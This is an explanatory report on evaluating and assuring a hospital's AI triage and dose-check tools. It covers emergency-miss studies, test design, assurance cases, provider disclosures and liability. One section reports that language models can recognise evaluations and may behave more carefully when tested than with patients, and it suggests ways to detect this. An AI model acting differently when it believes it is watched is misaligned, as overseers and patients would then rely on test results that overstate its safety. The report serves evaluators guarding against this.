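| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93% | 7% |
| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 160 | 77% | 23% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48% | 52% not urgent enough |

The 64 answers about emergencies came from only four cases, two about asthma and two about ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes. In a separate set of 128 answers about strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and torn aortas, the product never understated the urgency. The product's overall miss rate therefore depends on how common each kind of emergency is. These figures would imply a miss rate of about 5% if nine in ten real emergencies were of the more obvious kind in the second set, and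 about 26% if half were.

Giving the product blood test results and other findings raised its overall accuracy from 55% to 78%, mainly because it stopped sending people with sore throats to the doctor. The findings did not help in emergencies, where the product missed 56% of cases with them and 47% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Comments from friends and relatives mattered only in borderline cases, where they multiplied the odds of a changed recommendation by an estimated 11.7 (95% interval 3.7 to 36.6). Some comments were reassuring and others were false alarms, which may be why the changes went in both directions. Of the 32 answers that changed after a comment, 30 stayed within the range the physicians considered acceptable. If the woman who says her tight chest is probably nothing has a worse than borderline case, and the model treats it as borderline, she is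 at more risk than these figures suggest. The study found no significant effect of race or sex, but it was too small to rule out an important difference. Between Black and white patients, the data are compatible with anything from 8 percentage points fewer missed cases to 14 points more.

### OpenAI's reply and a retest on later models

Brianna Bower, an OpenAI spokesperson, told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study's design did not match how health conversations in ChatGPT usually unfold, and called the result misleading about real use. OpenAI also told Medical Economics that it had built the product for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that it had given only a limited number of people access while it worked on the product's safety. According to OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026), OpenAI argued that researchers in an earlier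 study of chatbots' medical advice had used an older version, whose faults the company had since partly corrected.

Ramaswamy and colleagues anticipated the first objection. Their cases were clear and complete, and they expected a product that failed on those to do no better with real patients' confused messages.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested that expectation. They gave the original 60 cases to six later models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They also rewrote each case as a patient might put it, with the same facts, and had a physician check the rewrites. Then they varied whether the model had to pick a letter or could answer freely. On the four emergency cases, the results were:

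| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Patient's own words | Free text | 50% |
| Patient's own words | One letter | 21% |

All the free-text answers with low ratings were classed as advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, but much of the advice was more careful than that label suggests. For the diabetic patient without blood tests, the models typically advised checking glucose and ketones at once, seeing a doctor that day, and going to the emergency department if the values were high or the patient could not measure them. The two language models used as judges often classed this advice as "within 24 to 48 hours". In an earlier experiment with a similar asthma case, the format had the opposite effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 answers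 when it had to choose a letter, and in all 25 when it could write freely.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues also question the standard. The physician who reviewed their results did not agree that the asthma patient, who could still speak in full sentences, had to go to the emergency department at once. Asthma accounted for most of the original 52%.

This is a strong objection to quoting 52% as the rate at which chatbots miss emergencies, but a weaker defence of ChatGPT Health, which Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test because it was unavailable in Australia. Their retest also used only four emergency cases, and they point out that each format produced new answers, so part of the difference may be in the advice and not just in the scoring. Nobody tested what patients do with a conditional answer. A man who reads "go to hospital if your ketones are high" but has no ketone meter can't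 tell whether the advice applies to him, and may not go.

Later models have done better in other tests, though not well enough for level D. In the psychiatric test, Weilnhammer and colleagues found that 15 models together understated the urgency of 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5%. The other 763 of the 786 errors across the whole test overstated urgency. The models expressed high confidence in all 23 dangerous answers, so confidence did not help identify them. OpenAI reports that physicians found fewer missed warning signs in answers from GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May 2026, than in answers from older models or from other physicians. That is encouraging, but the comparison is the company's own and does not measure how often the model misses emergencies. Mount Sinai's team plans to test updated versions of ChatGPT Health.

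### Poor and excellent results in the same month

Two reports from October 2026 seem to contradict each other. UVA Research News' *Study Finds AI Still Falls Short on Safety* (2026) describes MedGuard, a set of 1,000 questions that tests whether models treat patients fairly, protect their privacy, resist manipulation, cope with misspellings and everyday language, and correct false statements. All 16 models tested scored lower on these questions than on ordinary medical knowledge questions. They did worst on race, with an average score of 0.11. In that test, the models predicted a patient's risk of death or cost of care, and counted as fair only if the prediction stayed the same when the researchers changed the patient's race. Five medical professionals who answered 200 of the MedGuard questions did better on average than the four models chosen for comparison.

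Eight days later, in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), Microsoft AI announced that its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, had far outperformed physicians. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians with reference works and 22% for physicians without them. On more typical emergency department cases, it reports scores of 80% for the system and 47% for physicians.

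Both results can be right, because the tests measured different things.

| | ChatGPT Health | MedGuard | MAI-DxO |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the researchers tested | A consumer product on a small model | 16 models | A system of several cooperating AI agents |
| Task | Decide how urgent a case is | Answer safely and consistently | Find the diagnosis |
| Information | One message | One question | The system can ask for more and order tests |
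| What counts as failure | Advice that is too slow or too urgent | For example, a prediction that changes with race | A wrong diagnosis |

The task probably matters most for the hospital group. In the asthma cases, ChatGPT Health could correctly identify a moderate flare-up and still not send the patient to hospital. Such answers would have passed a test of diagnosis. MedGuard supports this point, since the same models scored higher on knowledge than on safety.

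MAI-DxO could also gather the facts it needed, whereas ChatGPT Health had to decide from one message. According to IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, MAI-DxO did best with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and much of its improvement came from stronger underlying models rather than from how Microsoft arranged them.

Each test is demanding in a different way. MedGuard counts any change in a prediction as unfair, even one too small to affect treatment. The physicians in Microsoft's test worked alone on cases that would normally go to specialists, so the 36% figure does not measure how often hospitals diagnose such patients correctly. The cases were simulations, and Microsoft plans a study with real patients in Boston. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that an OpenAI reasoning model matched and often outperformed doctors on cases taken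 from real records at a Boston emergency department.

None of these scores is a miss rate for the hospital's app. A group that chose its model because of its 83% score still wouldn't know whether the app sends the woman with the tight chest to hospital.

### Building a test set for the urgency advice

The group first has to define failure. For the urgency advice, a critical miss could be any conversation after which a patient with an emergency would reach care later than her condition allows if she followed the advice. Clinicians should write down this definition before testing starts, or they may be tempted to excuse the answers they get.

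The best source of test cases is the group's own history. It can look up what patients its hospitals treated for heart attacks, strokes or sepsis had first told the nurse line or written in the app. This finds emergencies that nobody recognised at the time. New conversations from a supervised trial are another source. In *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot*, a study of a chatbot for people with Parkinson's disease, a separate AI model screened all conversations, people reviewed those it flagged, and neurologists judged the critical ones. The group should also have clinicians read a random sample of unflagged conversations, because the screening model will miss some problems.

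Clinicians will have to write cases for dangers too rare to appear in the records. They can also alter existing cases. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* describes a method for test sets on which models already score near the top. When a model answers a question correctly, researchers change the question to test whether the model understood it. The clinicians could replace "pain" with "tightness", add a question about parking, or have a husband say that it is only indigestion. These changes test robustness, but all versions of a case still count as one case in the sample-size formula.

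One physician's opinion is not enough to establish the right answer for a test case. Weilnhammer and colleagues had five to eight clinicians rate each of their 112 cases, and two clinicians rating the same case agreed only 63% of the time. In 62 cases, at least three-quarters of the raters agreed. In 48 others, the ratings fell almost entirely into two neighbouring levels, so the researchers accepted either. The group can do the same, and can also use patient outcomes where its records show them.

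**Rare dangers.** A random sample of conversations would contain few emergencies, so the group has to collect them deliberately. It could collect 299 cases of each of three kinds: obvious emergencies, illnesses that are getting worse, and emergencies that patients play down. If the app misses none, the group can claim a miss rate below 1 in 100 for each kind, however common that kind is. Each claim has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one of the three is wrong could be about 14%. The group also needs several hundred harmless cases to measure how often the app sends people to hospital unnecessarily.

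If five clinicians each spend three minutes on every emergency, rating the 897 cases takes about 224 hours of their combined time. Testing against a limit of 1 in 10,000 would take more than 22,000 hours, and the group would run out of real cases long before finishing.

**Conversations and repeated runs.** The tests should use the finished app, with its documents and guardrails in place. Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that about 60% of the free-text answers depended on information the model did not have, and that 37% asked the patient something. They recommend writing the patient's replies in advance, so the model can ask its questions before anyone scores its advice. For the woman with the tight chest, the script would include whether the tightness spreads to her arm. It would also need to cover questions she cannot answer, such as what her blood pressure is.

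Each case also needs several runs. Five are a start, but a model that misses a case one time in ten will still answer it correctly in all five runs 59% of the time. More runs also don't make up for having too few cases. The 415 answers about psychiatric emergencies came from only 28 cases and 15 models. Weilnhammer and colleagues took this into account and found a probable range of 1.8% to 15.9% for the true miss rate. If the answers had been independent, the range would have been 4% to 8%.

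The score should reflect how severely an error could harm the patient. *First, Do NOHARM*, a study by Stanford and Harvard researchers reported by PPC Land, scored 31 models by the harm their recommendations could do in 100 real primary care cases. The best models made 12 to 15 severe errors per 100 cases and the worst made more than 40. For the urgency advice, telling a patient with a heart attack to wait until morning is a critical error. Telling her to drive to hospital when she needs an ambulance is a serious one. Sending a patient with a cold to the emergency department is minor, but it has its own limit because it can happen hundreds of times a week.

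Severe errors are rarer than errors in general, so estimating how often they occur takes more cases. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, for example, only 9 of the 23 answers that understated a high-risk breathing problem did so severely. The three models gave 1, 3 and 5 of these 9 answers, too few to show which model is safest.

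The group has to set a stopping rule in advance, deciding when the test ends and what counts as a pass. Suppose the app misses 1 emergency in 100. It will pass a test of 299 cases by luck 5% of the time. If the developers adjust the prompt after each failure and retest with new cases, for up to ten tests in all, the chance of passing at least once is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%, even if none of the adjustments helped. A lucky pass is even more likely if they reuse the old cases, because they will have adjusted the prompt to fit them. The group should therefore keep separate cases for development, use fresh ones for the formal test, and require more cases for every further attempt.

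A rule that allows no misses can reject good systems. An app that misses 1 emergency in 1,000 would fail the 299-case test about 26% of the time. If the group instead tests 473 cases and allows one miss, a pass supports the same claim, and that app would fail only about 8% of the time. The group's clinicians should still read the conversation behind any miss, since it may reveal a fault that affects many patients.

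### When the model recognises a test

Fraile Navarro and colleagues note that language models change their behaviour when they recognise an evaluation. If the model is more careful in tests than with patients, the group's results will be too good. One study they cite, *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), by Joe Needham and colleagues, asked models which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Models have become far more capable since then, so the group should assume that its model can recognise an ordinary test.

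Medical tests of AI models are often easy to recognise as tests because few people in an emergency write the way the prompts are written. The cases in the ChatGPT Health study had headings, exact durations and counts of inhaler use, followed by an instruction to choose one of four letters and state a confidence score. In the psychiatric test, the typical message was 564 words long.

A model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave different advice as a letter than as free text, but the format alone could have been the reason. The group can separate the effect of format from the effect of recognising a test by running each case twice in the same format, once as a patient would send it and once with an obvious sign of a test, such as "Case 14 of 299". If the app misses 12 emergencies without the sign and 3 with it, the model probably behaves more cautiously when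 it detects a test.

The group can make its tests harder for the model to recognise by using real messages, with names and other identifying details replaced, and sending them through the app at ordinary times of day. It should then compare the test results with those from the one-month trial, in which a nurse reads every conversation and judges the advice the model gave to real patients. If the tests predicted a miss rate of 1% and the nurse finds 4%, the group should plan for 4%, whether the model recognised the tests or the test cases were poorly chosen. But a trial at one clinic can reveal only a large difference. If 30 patients with emergencies use the app that month and it misses none of them, the true miss rate could still be more than 9%.

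## Writing the assurance case and keeping it valid

The hospital group now has hazard ratings, a table of maximum doses, and test results for the model and the nurses. Someone still has to decide whether all this justifies switching on the dose check. To support that decision, the group can write an assurance case (also called a safety case), which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting.

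*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry, which adopted them in 1965 in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Offshore oil and the railways followed after major accidents in the 1980s, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017. Under this approach, a regulator sets a goal and the operator has to show how it meets that goal, which suits industries that change too fast for detailed rules.

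### Claim, context, argument, evidence and doubts

A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "no nurse receives an approval for a dose above the table's limit". The context is where the claim has to hold, including the wards, the drugs and the version of the program. The evidence might be 2,400 passed tests.

The argument is the explanation of why those tests support the claim. Without it, a reader cannot tell whether 2,400 tests are enough. Here, the program reads only the drug, the dose, the patient's weight and a kidney value. The tests cover every row of the table just above and just below its limit, and a code reviewer found no other way to release an order.

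The case must also state the doubts, meaning anything that could make the claim false even though the evidence is sound. For example, the weight in the chart could be wrong. The group can reduce this doubt, for instance by having the program flag any weight that differs from the previous one by more than a fifth. Alternatively, the group can accept the doubt and record why and who accepted it.

Engineers often draw the case as a tree, for example in Goal Structuring Notation. They divide the top claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to support with evidence.

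An assurance case can degenerate into paperwork. Habli and colleagues cite the review that followed the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan, which highlighted this danger. They also acknowledge that critics have found little robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation, and that industries adopt them mainly because they seem sensible. The group should therefore value its case for the gaps it exposes, and not treat the finished document as evidence in itself.

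### The BIG argument

Habli and colleagues propose an outline for AI safety cases that they call BIG, for balanced, integrated and grounded.

A balanced case weighs safety against other values. If the group sends the model a patient's whole chart, the model is more likely to detect a bleeding ulcer, but an outside company also receives the patient's psychiatric history. The case should record how the group decided what to send, and patients or their representatives should have a say in that decision.

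An integrated case connects clinical and technical reasoning. In the paper's example, an AI system recommends treatment for sepsis in intensive care. Clinicians identify a hazard, such as recommending a drug that raises blood pressure for a patient whose pressure is already high. Developers then penalise the model for that recommendation during training, and the case links the two steps so a reader can follow them. The hospital group does not control its model's training, so it must link each hazard to a control outside the model.

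A grounded assurance case connects evidence about AI to ordinary safety engineering. It should include a benchmark score only if the score is relevant to one of the hazards.

The outline has four parts. The first covers ethics, and the second covers the whole system around the model, including monitoring, backup and human oversight. The third is for models trained for a single purpose, such as recognising pedestrians. The fourth covers the dangerous capabilities of general models and the strength of their guardrails. The group can write the first two parts for its dose check and skip the third. It can write little of the fourth, since the provider has most of the evidence. *What's Your Context*, by Feakins and colleagues, builds on the BIG argument for organisations like this one that use closed models in safety-critical work.

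### The dispute over AI companies' safety cases

The AI companies Anthropic and Google DeepMind also use the term "safety case" in their safety frameworks, and the UK's AI Security Institute set out a research agenda for safety cases in 2024. These cases mostly concern upstream safety, such as whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that this work relies on the reputation of safety cases but leaves out most of the method. Their main complaint is that much of it justifies releasing a finished model because testers found nothing wrong with it, whereas the reasoning in an established safety case starts before development and continues until the operator retires the system. An aircraft engine, for example, is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and passing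 tests is only one part of the argument.

Feakins and colleagues also criticize how researchers construct these arguments. One published example places evidence directly under the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, with no argument connecting the two. Another proposal would turn successful safety cases into fixed standards, although safety cases exist to avoid such standards.

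Others doubt safety cases altogether. Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, suggests that they have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Bowen and colleagues object that a developer needs only one convincing case and can then stop testing. Feakins and colleagues reply that both objections apply to a case written at the end to confirm a decision. Established practice instead requires developers to collect evidence about risks throughout, and Britain's military keeps reassessing its equipment until retiring it.

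This reply accurately describes good practice, but Greenblatt's worry remains. People who have to argue that a system is safe have a reason to look for supporting evidence, no matter when they start. The hospital group could reduce that pressure by paying a pharmacist from outside the project to look for flaws in the case.

The AI companies' approach also has merit, because a provider cannot describe every hospital that will use its model and so has to argue about capabilities in general. Habli and colleagues call that work essential. Some of the criticised researchers do discuss earlier stages of development, though briefly. The criticism also compares only methods, and does not show that assurance cases covering a system's whole life prevent more accidents.

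A provider's case that its model will not help terrorists gives the hospital no evidence about whether the model will correctly state the maximum dose of enoxaparin.

### A short case for the dose check

The group's top claim could read: "The dose check is acceptably safe for nurses on adult wards, with these versions of the model and the dose table." The group defines "acceptably safe" as at most one dangerous order a year reaching a patient after the model approved it. The context excludes the emergency drugs that nurses may give without waiting for the check.

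The top claim divides into four:

1. The fixed limit or a pharmacist catches the model's errors.
2. Other uses cannot interfere with the dose check.
3. The routing is declared.
4. The group controls changes.

The table divides three of these further and marks who vouches for the evidence.

| Claim | Evidence | Who vouches for it | Open doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a. The program holds every order above the limit | Tests of every row, review of the code | Hospital | The chart may contain a wrong weight |
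| 1b. A pharmacist catches dangerous orders below the limit | Trial with errors the model really made | Hospital | Pharmacists may be less careful outside a trial |
| 2a. Text from other uses reaches the dose check only through the chart | Product code, logs of the model's full input | Hospital | A letter the model drafted may contain a wrong dose |
| 2b. If other uses delay an answer, the nurse sees "NOT CHECKED" | Tests of the ten-second deadline | Hospital | Nurses may learn to ignore the message |
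| 2c. The dose check has its own cache and reserved capacity | Contract, provider's description | **Provider** | The hospital cannot inspect the servers |
| 3. Only the nurses' form leads to the dose check | Tests of every entrance | Hospital | A nurse may ask the letter-writing tool about a dose |
| 4a. The model stays on one version | Version label on each answer | **Provider** | The serving software may change under the same label |
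| 4b. The group tests each change before nurses rely on it | Change log, test results | Hospital | Nobody may tell the group about a change |

Writing out claim 1 exposes a flaw in the original design. The pharmacist reviewed only the orders that the program held, so an ordinary dose of the wrong drug reached the nurse with the model's approval and without a pharmacist's review. Claim 1b requires a pharmacist to review every new prescription before the first dose, preferably before seeing the model's answer. If the group has 300 new prescriptions a day and each review takes two minutes, the reviews take ten hours of pharmacists' time a day.

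Even that may not be enough. In the earlier example, the model wrongly approves 100 dangerous orders a year, 30 of them below the limit. A pharmacist who catches 90% of the 30 leaves three, and the nurses would have to stop two of those. Nurses might catch 90% of errors in general, but an error that has already got past a pharmacist is probably harder to spot than most.

The group could add the rule that each drug must match a diagnosis on the chart. If the rule stops 20 of the 30 dangerous orders a year, and the pharmacist still catches 90% of the other ten, one a year gets through, which is the most the claim allows.

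The calculation also shows how much depends on the provider. If the provider changed the model without telling the hospital, making claim 4a false, the program would still hold every overdose it held before, because it does not use the model. But if the new version made twice as many wrong approvals below the limit, two dangerous orders a year would get through instead of one. The hospital would discover this only through its scheduled tests. A group that has the choice should arrange its controls so that a false statement from the provider weakens as few claims as possible.

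Evidence that each component works does not show that the whole product works. Neumann and Singh describe a workplace chatbot to which an employee writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed." A database adds the employee's recent late-night messages, an outside service labels the case a crisis, and the employer receives a formal report about what was momentary stress. In the dose check, the model might answer "approved, but only if the kidney test is recent". A filter that removes medical advice could delete the condition, and the form would display only "approved", even though the model and the filter had both worked as their makers intended. The group therefore needs to test the assembled product to support every claim that involves more than one component.

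### What the group needs from the provider

The next table sets out what the group should ask for, alongside examples of what OpenAI and Anthropic have already made public.

| Information | Why the group needs it | Public examples |
|---|---|---|
| Version identity | To know which test results still apply | OpenAI returns a "system fingerprint" with answers |
| Notice of changes | To test before nurses rely on the new version | OpenAI publishes release notes, but did not announce the sycophantic GPT-4o update in advance |
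| Test results | To decide what to test more closely | OpenAI publishes system cards, which describe a model's tests and safeguards, and overall results on health questions |
| Known failures | To look for the same failures in the dose check | OpenAI explained the causes of the sycophancy and the goblins afterwards |
| Incident reports | To find out whether a fault affected its patients | Anthropic explained three serving faults in 2025, and OpenAI reports on outages |
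| Service levels | To plan for delays and failures | OpenAI sells priority processing, though a fault in June 2026 slowed those customers too |

These accounts are useful and some are unusually frank, but most of the detail came after the event, when a hospital might already have relied on the faulty answers for days or weeks.

The group should therefore put the important items in its contract, with deadlines. NSO's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* advises healthcare buyers to use their bargaining power to seek information that helps them monitor the tool, adequate insurance for the developer, and an agreement that the disclaimers in the terms of use do not apply. It also suggests seeking indemnification, a promise to cover the buyer's losses. According to ArentFox Schiff's *AI Service Agreements in Health Care*, vendors may resist broad indemnification, especially where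 they use data to improve models for other clients.

If the group cannot get everything, notice of changes and a reliable version label are more useful to the assurance case than indemnification, because they can help prevent an injury and indemnification only determines who pays for it.

### Updating the model

Claim 4b needs a procedure that staff follow for every new version. It has five steps:

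1. **Freeze everything else.** Nobody edits the prompt, the dose table or the filters until the update is complete. If several things changed at once and the results got worse, the group could not tell which change was to blame.
2. **Rerun the critical tests.** The new version has to meet every limit that the group set in advance. The tests take about a week.
3. **Try the new version beside the old one.** For two weeks, both versions receive every real order, but nurses see only the old version's answers. At 2,000 checks a day, that gives 28,000 comparisons. If the versions disagree on 1% of them, pharmacists have 280 orders to judge, without knowing which version gave which answer.
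4. **Release in stages.** One ward uses the new version for a week, then one hospital for a week, then the whole group, with close monitoring for two more weeks. The group decides beforehand which results would stop the release.
5. **Keep a way back.** Staff practise switching to the old version while the provider still offers it. They also practise working with only the program and the pharmacists, because that is the only way back once the old version is gone.

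The side-by-side trial does not reveal errors that both versions make, so pharmacists should also judge a random sample of orders on which the versions agree. Two weeks of real orders will probably include no tenfold overdose, so the group still needs its prepared cases. The trial also cannot show how nurses will respond to the new answers, which may be longer or sound more confident. The group will learn that only when the first ward starts using the new version.

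The whole procedure takes seven weeks, so the group needs more than seven weeks' notice before the provider withdraws the old version. If an urgent security fix doesn't allow that much time, the group can run the dose check without the model until the new version has passed.

### What reopens the case

An assurance case is valid only for the system and setting it describes. Some events that should reopen it are obvious, such as a new model version, an injury, or a plan to use the dose check on a children's ward. Others are easy to miss:

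- The system fingerprint changes although the version name stays the same.
- Somebody edits a prompt template that several uses share.
- The hospital adds a drug to its stock that the table does not list.
- Nurses start to accept the model's answers faster than before.
- The provider reports a fault on servers that the dose check may have used.

A new low-stakes use of the same installation should also reopen the case, because claim 2 covers only the uses that existed when the group's engineers wrote it. Suppose the communications department starts translating its newsletter with the same model. If the newsletter has its own account and prompt, somebody can probably confirm within an hour that claim 2 still holds. If the newsletter shares the dose check's account, a long translation could use up the request limit just before the evening medicines.

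A tool that tidies the wording of ward notes would be a more dangerous addition, because the dose check reads those notes. If the tool shortens "stop enoxaparin if the bleeding returns" to "enoxaparin", it removes the instruction that would have led the model to flag the next dose. The group would have to rate this seemingly clerical tool by how its output affects the dose check, and the rating would be much higher than for a tool that only corrects commas.

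To catch such cases, the group can require anyone who wants to add a use to first state what the new use will share with the existing ones and who or what will read its output. Each claim also needs a named owner who can suspend the dose check if the claim no longer holds.

### Dividing responsibility among physicians, developers and hospitals

Naming an owner for each claim raises the question of who is liable if the claim is false. On 29 October 2026 the American Medical Association, the largest physicians' group in the United States, published a brief that assigns separate duties to physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy AI (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). The association argues that physicians should not have to protect patients from harm by AI when much of its development and use is outside their control. The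 brief also criticises the indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*).

The underlying principle, which Tanner (2026) reports in *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*, is that accountability should go to whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent harm. For the dose check, the provider would answer for the version label and for disclosing known failures. The hospital group would answer for the dose table, the routing and the number of pharmacists on duty. A pharmacist would answer for her own judgement, provided she had what she needed to exercise it.

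In November the association went further and called for new laws, as Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*. These would protect physicians from liability if they used an AI product as intended and it still injured a patient. AI companies would have to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. An organisation that required staff to use a particular product would be responsible for harmful errors that resulted.

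The association represents physicians, so it has an interest in this outcome. A broad shield could also give users less reason to check the model's answers carefully. The shield's scope depends on what "as intended" means. If the instructions for the dose check require a person to compare each answer with the chart, someone who skipped that step did not use the model as intended.

Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how the systems perform, while device makers oppose monitoring duties that ignore a product's risk. For now, hospitals and clinicians carry most of the liability. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, told Tanner that care providers remain liable in most US states when they use an AI tool. In an Alabama case about a death after heart screening, the software's developer escaped liability because its licence left the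 final medical decision to doctors. But Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, says courts are increasingly holding the companies that design, train and deploy AI responsible for what it does.

Legal risk is also a poor guide to safety. The scale in NSO's material includes how likely an error is, who could catch it and how much harm it could do, much like a hazard table. It also includes how attractive the patient's case would be to a lawyer. That is sensible for an insurer, but a hospital that used it in its assurance case would give less protection to patients who are unlikely to sue.

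### Signs of a bad case

A reader can quickly spot some weak cases by checking whether the tests predate the current model. If the tests come from March and the provider replaced the model in June, the results describe a system that nurses no longer use. The case should therefore state the model version and configuration that produced each result.

A guardrail of unknown strength is harder to notice because the case usually describes it in reassuring terms, such as "The provider's safety filters block harmful answers." The reader should ask what share of the model's real dosing errors the filters stopped, and how many good answers they blocked. If nobody has measured this, the group should write the case as if the filters stopped nothing.

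The third sign is that the human reviewer doesn't have enough time. A former medical examiner writes in KevinMD's *clinical ai liability lands on you not the vendor* (2026) that a real review requires the records, enough time to compare them and the authority to reach a different decision. Someone who only signs a finished recommendation takes on a reviewer's liability without those conditions. The group can check its own logs for this. If a pharmacist has two hours for the day's 300 new prescriptions, she has 24 seconds for each, but the 90% catch rate in claim 1b came from a trial in which she had two minutes for each.
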